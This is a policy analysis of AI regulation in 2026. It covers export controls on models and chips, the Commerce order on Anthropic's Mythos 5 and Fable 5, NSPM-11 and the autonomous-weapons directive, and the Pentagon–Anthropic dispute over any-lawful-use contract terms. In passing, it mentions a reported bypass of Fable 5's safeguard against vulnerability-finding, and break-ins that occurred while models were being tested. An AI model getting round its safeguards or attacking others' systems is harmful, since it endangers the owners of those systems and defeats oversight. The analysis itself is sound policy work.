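In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, added AI models to its own control list. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The threshold for models was 10^26 training operations, the figure that California and New York later used. Because openly published weights were exempt, the control applied most clearly to models that developers keep to themselves, which product law struggles to cover, but only when the weights were transferred.

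No exporter ever had to comply with the control on model weights. BIS's *Advanced compute resources* gave companies 120 days to prepare for most of the rule. In May 2025, days before that period ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had protested. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so the entry for model weights remained in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

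In the meantime, the government had shown that it could control a model without a list entry. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that he ordered the company to stop exporting them to any destination and to any foreign national, wherever that person was. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia would obtain or use them. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied partly on a catch-all rule about such users.

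The mention of foreign nationals matters for AI used in-house because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned that this could affect a customer's foreign employees even if they used the models only through an internal tool. Read literally, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Export control can therefore restrict who uses a model inside a laboratory, but it does so by nationality, and everyone else can still do the same dangerous work.

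Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all of them. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order had lasted 18 days.

The November rule that removed the weights entry also tightened control over chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the combined performance of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting the chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after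 the chips have arrived. A change of use can therefore trigger a duty years after the sale, which rarely happens under product-safety law.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of export bans and restrictions. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the export bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that exporting other models could require permission if they have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or certain world-leading capabilities.

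China would control the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Open-source exports, and Chinese companies running their own computing centres overseas, would get simpler licensing. These rules suit a country whose AI companies are winning foreign customers with low prices. The commerce ministry also gave protection against misuse as a reason for the controls, but the rules make less sense for that purpose, because a criminal can ask a model to write malicious software without having its weights.

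Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. A social media account linked to state television reported on 22 October that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration concerned transfer of the technology, not access to the service. So far, the system has let companies continue while telling the government what they are sending, which is more than most governments know about a model before its release.

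### One model crosses a border

Suppose a developer trains a closed general-purpose model that is very good at hacking and exceeds both the American and the Chinese thresholds. At first, only staff at headquarters use it, and all of them are citizens of the developer's home country. The developer then lets foreign customers use it over the internet, and finally copies the weights to a server abroad. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to a developer based in that jurisdiction. The US weights rule never took effect in practice, and the Chinese list is a draft.

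| Step | EU Dual-Use Regulation | US weights rule, January 2025 | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use it at home | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, because no foreigner has access | Not covered |
| Foreigners use it over the internet | Probably not covered, because they never receive the weights | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Weights move to a server abroad | Covered only if a list entry or catch-all clause applies | Licence needed, with exceptions for allied countries | Covered | Permission needed, or a ban if the training data were sensitive |

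Only the American order covers the second step, and only because an official decided to send a letter about two named models. None of the rules covers the first step, however dangerous the model is. The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing models on their own systems, and a model's attack on a foreign computer is not an export if its weights stay where they are. Export control is designed to keep dangerous items away from foreign adversaries, on the assumption that those items are safe enough at home.

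### Control inside the laboratory

In biology, one form of dual-use control begins before anything leaves the lab. A study of how a virus spreads between mammals may help to make a vaccine, but it could also show someone how to start a pandemic. The United States oversees such work mainly through conditions on federal research grants. The government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential sets out the current system.

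The policy combines a list of biological agents with a list of worrying results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The lead scientist must judge whether an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce one of these results. A review body at the university or institute then checks that judgement, weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency must approve the plan before the work starts. The agency's parent department must also review experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Scientists must keep watching for unexpected results after approval. An institution that ignores the rules can lose its federal funding.

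AI regulation has little like this. A comparable rule would make a developer assess a planned training run for dangerous abilities, get someone else to review the assessment, and stop to reassess if the model turned out more capable than expected. It would apply even if the developer never meant to release the model.

The policy's weakness is that it relies on federal research funding. A private company that takes no such funding can follow the policy voluntarily but isn't required to. Separate federal rules require every laboratory, public or private, to register before it holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but those rules mainly govern secure possession and cover only a few kinds of experiment. The problem would be worse in AI, because private investors and customers pay for the largest models. A condition on research grants would mostly bind universities, which can't afford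 to train models of that size.

The American system has also been unsettled since 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was in place. The 2024 policy had been due to take effect the next day. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, but that deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, with proposals for legislation if existing powers were not enough. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health, the largest American funder of medical research, asked grant holders to identify which of their own projects met the order's definition.

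### Who measures the danger?

A law triggered by a model's capabilities would avoid the dispute under the AI Act over whether an in-house model has reached the market. It could apply as soon as the model was able to do something dangerous, whether its owner was a company, a ministry or an army. To apply it, however, someone would have to find out what the model can do.

Counting operations or parameters is the easiest method, but the thresholds go out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate that Stix and colleagues use, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below the American threshold. China's parameter count is easy to check but no more reliable, because developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The draft's alternative, "world-leading"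 capability, depends on what rivals have achieved, so the controls could stop covering a model once rivals overtake it, even though it is no safer than before.

Testing measures the danger more directly, but experts can disagree about the results. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it knew of a way to bypass the safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had found only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company. Freifeld reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested the model before its release and approved it. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its AI, so outsiders had no good way to tell how much the test result had influenced the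 order.

In most cases, the person who first judges whether the rules apply is the one with the strongest reason to find no problem. Exporters classify their own software, and biologists decide whether their own experiments need review. A catch-all clause that depends on what the exporter knows may even discourage the exporter from asking what a customer wants the software for. The biological policy handles this better than export control because a second body checks the biologist's decision before work begins, although that body usually belongs to the same institution.

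A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would also reward developers for not testing for them. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use already has this flaw. The law would have to require testing first, based on a crude measure such as the size of the training run, and then place stricter duties on developers whose models turned out to be dangerous. A threshold that measures danger poorly can still be good enough to decide which models must be tested, as long as officials lower it when training becomes more efficient.

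## What rules bind US defence and intelligence agencies?

Civilian agencies in the United States must test their riskier AI before they use it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set this requirement in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the AI's likely impact, monitor it in use and train the people who oversee it. These rules apply whether the agency bought or built the AI, so a federal version of the city's fraud score would need testing before launch. But the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

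The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines such systems. A government information system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, codebreaking, military command or equipment integral to a weapon. A system critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualifies, unless it does routine administrative work such as payroll or personnel management. A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

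That last category can produce odd results. OMB's rules apply if the Pentagon uses an AI tool on an ordinary office network to rank applicants for canteen jobs. They probably stop applying if it moves the tool to a permanently classified network, even though the risk to applicants is the same.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden dealt with national security systems separately in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually called NSM-25. It required agencies to protect human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety when they used AI for national security. A companion framework contained the detailed rules. It prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum risk-management practices, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)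 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

The prohibited uses included inferring someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, and removing humans from a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. However, several of the prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the minimum practices. A later president could also withdraw the whole framework without asking Congress.

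President Trump did so on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and replaced them with a policy built on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** agencies should modify commercial or open-source AI for their own needs. Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may build their own.
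- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

NSPM-11 has no category of high-impact uses. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance is already illegal, and its general duty to respect civil liberties doesn't specify what an analyst should check before using a new tool. Like most presidential memoranda, it creates no rights enforceable in court.

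The adaptation pillar matters most for AI that agencies build themselves. Under it, they should share these tools across the national security agencies where possible, and NSPM-11 orders joint exchanges of data and models to help. Sharing saves effort, but a model that one agency tested on satellite images of ships may do much worse on another agency's images of trucks. NSPM-11 does not expressly require a new test each time a tool moves to another agency.

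The assurance pillar also restricts vendors. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers, though not to Congress.

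In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Nguyen and Horowitz connect these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over any-lawful-use terms. An army has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off its software during an operation, but the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. OpenAI could shut down part of its own training system in July because it didn't need anyone else's permission. A company that found a similar fault in a military system would first have to persuade its customer, which may understand the model less well.

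### Documents due by October

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. Some were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and others within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The table lists the documents most relevant to safety and oversight.

| Due | Document | Who must produce it | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | New version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary | Not specified, but the 2023 version is public |
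| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | Not specified |
| 3 September | Annex on sensitive issues | Not specified | No, it is classified |
| 3 October | Strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary and head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes, after White House review |
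| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Defence secretary, through the NSA, and director of national intelligence | After review, "where appropriate" |

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, or whether the governance policy, the annex and the testing methods exist yet. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an unpublished document is late or secret.

The old framework lapsed immediately, but its replacement was not due for three months. Until a new policy takes effect, agencies are bound by the general duties in NSPM-11 and whatever internal rules they have kept.

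The governance policy could restore much of what the framework contained. The White House asked its drafters to stay as close as possible to the rules for other federal systems, and named M-25-21 as an example. If they keep close to those rules, an intelligence agency would again have to assess and test high-impact AI before using it. But the drafters need only follow those rules "to the extent appropriate", so they can drop any requirement they consider unsuitable for secret work.

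### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is older than either memorandum. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and aims to reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack.

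The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Congress has considered a provision, which ETO AGORA reproduces, that would require the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reasons.

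The directive covers weapons, but it is much less clear how far it covers software that helps people decide what to attack. A drone that chooses its own target is clearly covered. If Claude proposes a target and an officer approves it, as reportedly happened in Iran, the software may count as a planning tool rather than part of a weapon. A mistake in the proposal could still kill the same people as a mistake by the drone, especially if the officer has only seconds to check it.

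*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. The wider definition makes sense because it covers the decisions that put people at risk. It would need a limit, though, or the Pentagon might have to put every mapping program through a review designed for missiles.

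The update that NSPM-11 ordered could loosen the rules as easily as extend them. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in a client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the new version might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The Pentagon must also now review the directive every year, which is reasonable for a fast-moving technology but gives each defence secretary a regular opportunity to weaken the directive.

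### Which rules deal with reliability?

No memorandum can override the Constitution, acts of Congress or the law of armed conflict. These laws restrict what agencies may do with AI, but few directly address whether the AI works, for example whether an intelligence agency's own model wrongly flags an American as a terrorist.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. If an agency applies for a warrant and discloses that it used an AI model, the judge could ask how often the model is wrong. The constitutional right to due process comes closer to requiring reliability, because since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) courts have weighed the risk of a mistaken decision when judging whether government procedures are fair. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon used this test to reject the government's system for challenging a place on the no-fly list. The people who brought that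 case knew they could not board a plane, but someone an agency watches secretly may never learn that they are being watched.

Surveillance statutes mainly control whose communications an agency may collect and what it may do with them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for instance, generally requires a special court's approval to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. An agency could obey that law and still use a poor AI model to analyse the messages it collected.

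The Privacy Act of 1974 is an exception, because when agencies use records to make decisions about a person, it requires them to keep those records accurate enough to be fair to that person. But it covers only citizens and permanent residents, and it lets the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and law enforcement agencies exempt many of their records.

The law of armed conflict matters if the military wants to attack someone abroad whom the model has flagged. It limits harm to civilians and requires commanders to take feasible precautions before an attack. Relying on a tool known to make frequent mistakes could breach the duty to take precautions. But the law sets no acceptable error rate, and it judges commanders on the information they had at the time, so not knowing a model's faults may protect a commander more than testing the model would.

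The chain of command makes someone answerable for the decision. A commander who expects blame for a mistake has a reason to demand good evidence that a system works, but usually can't examine the model personally. If the system had passed the official tests, the commander could reasonably say that relying on it was not negligent, and accountability would then depend on how good the tests were.

The most direct requirements for reliability are therefore in Directive 3000.09 and the assurance pillar of NSPM-11, both of which the executive branch can rewrite. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It doesn't specify who chooses those conditions or how many failures are too many. "Steerability", the ability to make a system pursue given objectives, helps a commander but doesn't protect civilians if the objectives are bad.

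### Deregulation or continuity?

EPIC considers the new memorandum, NSPM-11, a serious loss. It argues that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights while giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. It also objects to the reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those protections away, but the wording could affect how an agency trains its staff or designs its checks.

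The administration says the old rules were slowing the military down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* accuses NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single vendors, but it gives no example of a project the rules delayed. It does report that eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, a month before the president rescinded NSM-25. So either the old rules were not much of an obstacle or officials were already ignoring them.

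Support also came from outside the White House. Rocco, writing for an advocacy group in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the plans to update military AI policy and hire more technical experts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argued that the memorandum marked a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

The two assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations found more continuity. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that the Biden approach sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new one brings testing inside the national security agencies. In-house testers can use classified data and realistic missions, which a civilian institute often can't, but they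 also work for agencies ordered to adopt AI faster. NSM-25 had explicitly let agencies run their own tests in addition to the civilian ones.

The memorandum's stated policy is to accelerate the use of AI, and it repealed a list of prohibitions before a replacement was ready, so Nguyen goes too far in calling it "neither deregulation nor acceleration". He is more persuasive when he points out that the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance but leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

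Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military capabilities, also sees more continuity than change. He supports making commanders responsible for AI and thinks an update to Directive 3000.09 makes sense, but he questions whether this White House will respect the checks that such a system depends on. That concern seems right, because NSPM-11 relies heavily on officials' judgement where the old framework had written limits. If the governance policy is strict, Horowitz's reading will look better than EPIC's, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee a strict policy.

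### What Congress has done

Congress could make some of these rules harder to repeal by writing them into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. On 10 June 2026, five days after NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a Democratic bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

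The draft would write the directive's review process into law and clarify what human judgement requires. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. This may be difficult with a large neural network, because a record of its inputs and outputs does not fully explain why it chose one target over another.

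The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The department would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help testers learn from unpublished mistakes. But the president's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both the new duties and the cut, the office would have to test more systems with far fewer people.

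The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft would not. The Arms Control Association adds that the draft protects people from domestic surveillance less specifically than other Democratic proposals did, and that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. The committee evidently wanted to control these weapons without reducing their number.

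The House Armed Services Committee addressed targeting software more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The directive would then cover systems like the one that reportedly proposed targets in Iran, even if an officer made the final decision. The effect would depend partly on how the Pentagon wrote the new rules, which the committee would leave it to draft.

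Neither version was law in mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's text. An earlier attempt to start debate in the full Senate had failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 votes in favour it needed. Legis1 attributes this to Democratic anger over a military conflict that Congress had not authorised, not to the AI provisions. The two chambers usually negotiate a final text late in the year, so these provisions could still change or be dropped.

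Even if they survive, the Senate committee's rules would bind only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the CIA. Nguyen suggests also putting the main safeguards into intelligence legislation, along with money for independent evaluation. Without such legislation, a CIA model that wrongly flags someone would still be subject mainly to rules the executive branch writes for itself.

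## Can a purchasing contract stand in for regulation?

Where no statute limits how an agency uses AI, the supplier can try to do so in the contract. Anthropic did this when it barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. How well such a term works depends on who signed the contract and what they can do if the other side breaks it.

### Three ways to buy a model

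The US government makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of standard clauses and procedures. Tillipman explains that a contractor in a dispute must usually keep working and seek relief afterwards, typically money, under the Contract Disputes Act. Money is a poor remedy when an agency breaks a contract's limits on use, because a vendor whose model was used for prohibited surveillance, for example, might struggle to show that it had lost anything.

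An Other Transaction agreement falls outside both the procurement rulebook and the Contract Disputes Act. The parties write their own terms on disputes and termination, so a vendor in a strong bargaining position could negotiate a right to suspend the service, while a weaker one might get no remedy. Anthropic's two-year award of July 2025 was an Other Transaction agreement. ML Strategies (2025) reports that the Pentagon announced awards to four AI developers that month.

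The government can also get a model as part of another contractor's product, as it does with Claude through Palantir's platform. The developer's limits on the model's use may then appear only in its commercial agreement with that contractor, known as the integrator.

| Route | Who can enforce a limit on use | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procurement contract | The developer, if it is the contractor | Usually a claim for money after the event |
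| Other Transaction agreement | The developer, if the agreement allows it | Whatever the parties negotiated |
| Model inside an integrator's platform | The developer against the integrator; the integrator against the government | Depends on both contracts |

The people the limit is meant to protect normally can't enforce it through any of these routes, because they are not parties to the contract. Someone under unlawful surveillance would have to rely on the Constitution or a surveillance statute instead.

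A vendor may also have a right to end the contract. Ending it stops future misuse at best, and also takes the model away from every legitimate user. The right may offer little protection in wartime, given the report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always contained the same two limits. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of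 vetting.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It kept the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for that use, and the limit on domestic surveillance because it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

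On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned the request into general policy. His AI strategy memo required the department to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. It also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering safeguards inside the model as well as written terms. By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a similar clause for them.

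On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

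Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That same day, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing its chief executive about contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

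Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Either would have given it a supplier on the terms it wanted. The measures it chose also showed other vendors what might happen to them if they refused.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its own Pentagon agreement. The company accepted any lawful use and described limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that it had rushed the deal. OpenAI has not published the full text or identified the type of contract, so outsiders can't tell what remedies the company has.

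After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, Altman announced amendments on 2 March, mainly an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. The restriction on agencies is easier to check than most limits because it depends on who uses the system rather than their purpose.

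Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in late April that permits the use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. According to press accounts, the agreement states that the AI is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. In a contract, "should not" is weaker than "shall not", so Google may have obtained a statement of intent rather than an enforceable ban.

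### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

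Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the first law, which concerns the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, change it, switch it off or see what users typed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only specific objection was that it did not trust the company.

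The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person", not an adversary, and covers efforts to "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The court held that limits trained into Claude could create a supply chain risk under this law, since they had already stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

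The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The majority in Washington gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin noted that the complaint rested on a remark by an unnamed executive, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

The words "any person" give the majority's reading some support. The government also has a reasonable argument that it can't inspect a model as it would a piece of hardware. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are too enormous and opaque for that. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. A restriction that the vendor discloses before the sale fits oddly in that list, and a buyer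 who dislikes it can choose another product.

In practice, both rulings can stand for now. The Washington decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor by lawful means (MeriTalk).

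Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed against the August judgment.

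The trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic warns in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling survives, fewer vendors will insist on limits, because doing so will risk all their defence business and not just one contract.

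### Why Tillipman thinks contracts are the wrong tool

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. A contract binds only its parties, who may negotiate it in secret and amend it within days, whereas a statute binds every agency and vendor within its scope and requires a public vote to change. OpenAI's amendment tightened the terms but still illustrates the problem, because the public learned of new rules on military surveillance from a chief executive's social media post.

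She also stresses the importance of who interprets the terms. An agency that believes a use is lawful can go ahead, and the vendor can object only afterwards. A tribunal might agree with the vendor months or years later, after the surveillance or attack has happened. Meanwhile, the administration is removing many of the standard procurement rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what each vendor can negotiate.

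Her argument is strongest against relying on contracts alone. A contractual limit can still make officials ask permission, create a written record and give a vendor grounds to complain publicly. Anthropic's two limits led to a national debate about military AI. But that debate took place because one company was willing to risk a great deal of money, and the limits did not protect anyone from an agency that used a different model.

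### Should the vendor have a say?

The Pentagon's supporters object that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic's executives are unelected, and a later management could drop both limits or add worse ones. The Pentagon also says Anthropic proposed that the military phone it for exceptions, which an officer can't be expected to do in the middle of an operation.

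That is a good argument against letting vendors make public policy, but Tillipman does not want them to make it either. She wants Congress to decide. An any-lawful-use clause gives the decision to the Pentagon, which applies whatever law exists. Where the law is old or silent, the clause permits uses that legislators may never have considered.

The objection also works better against Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance, because whether the state should conduct it is a political question. The other limit turns largely on a technical question, whether Claude can reliably choose targets without supervision. Suppliers of engines or explosives routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do. They are not claiming a veto over military policy when they do so, though the customer may want the right to ignore the warning.

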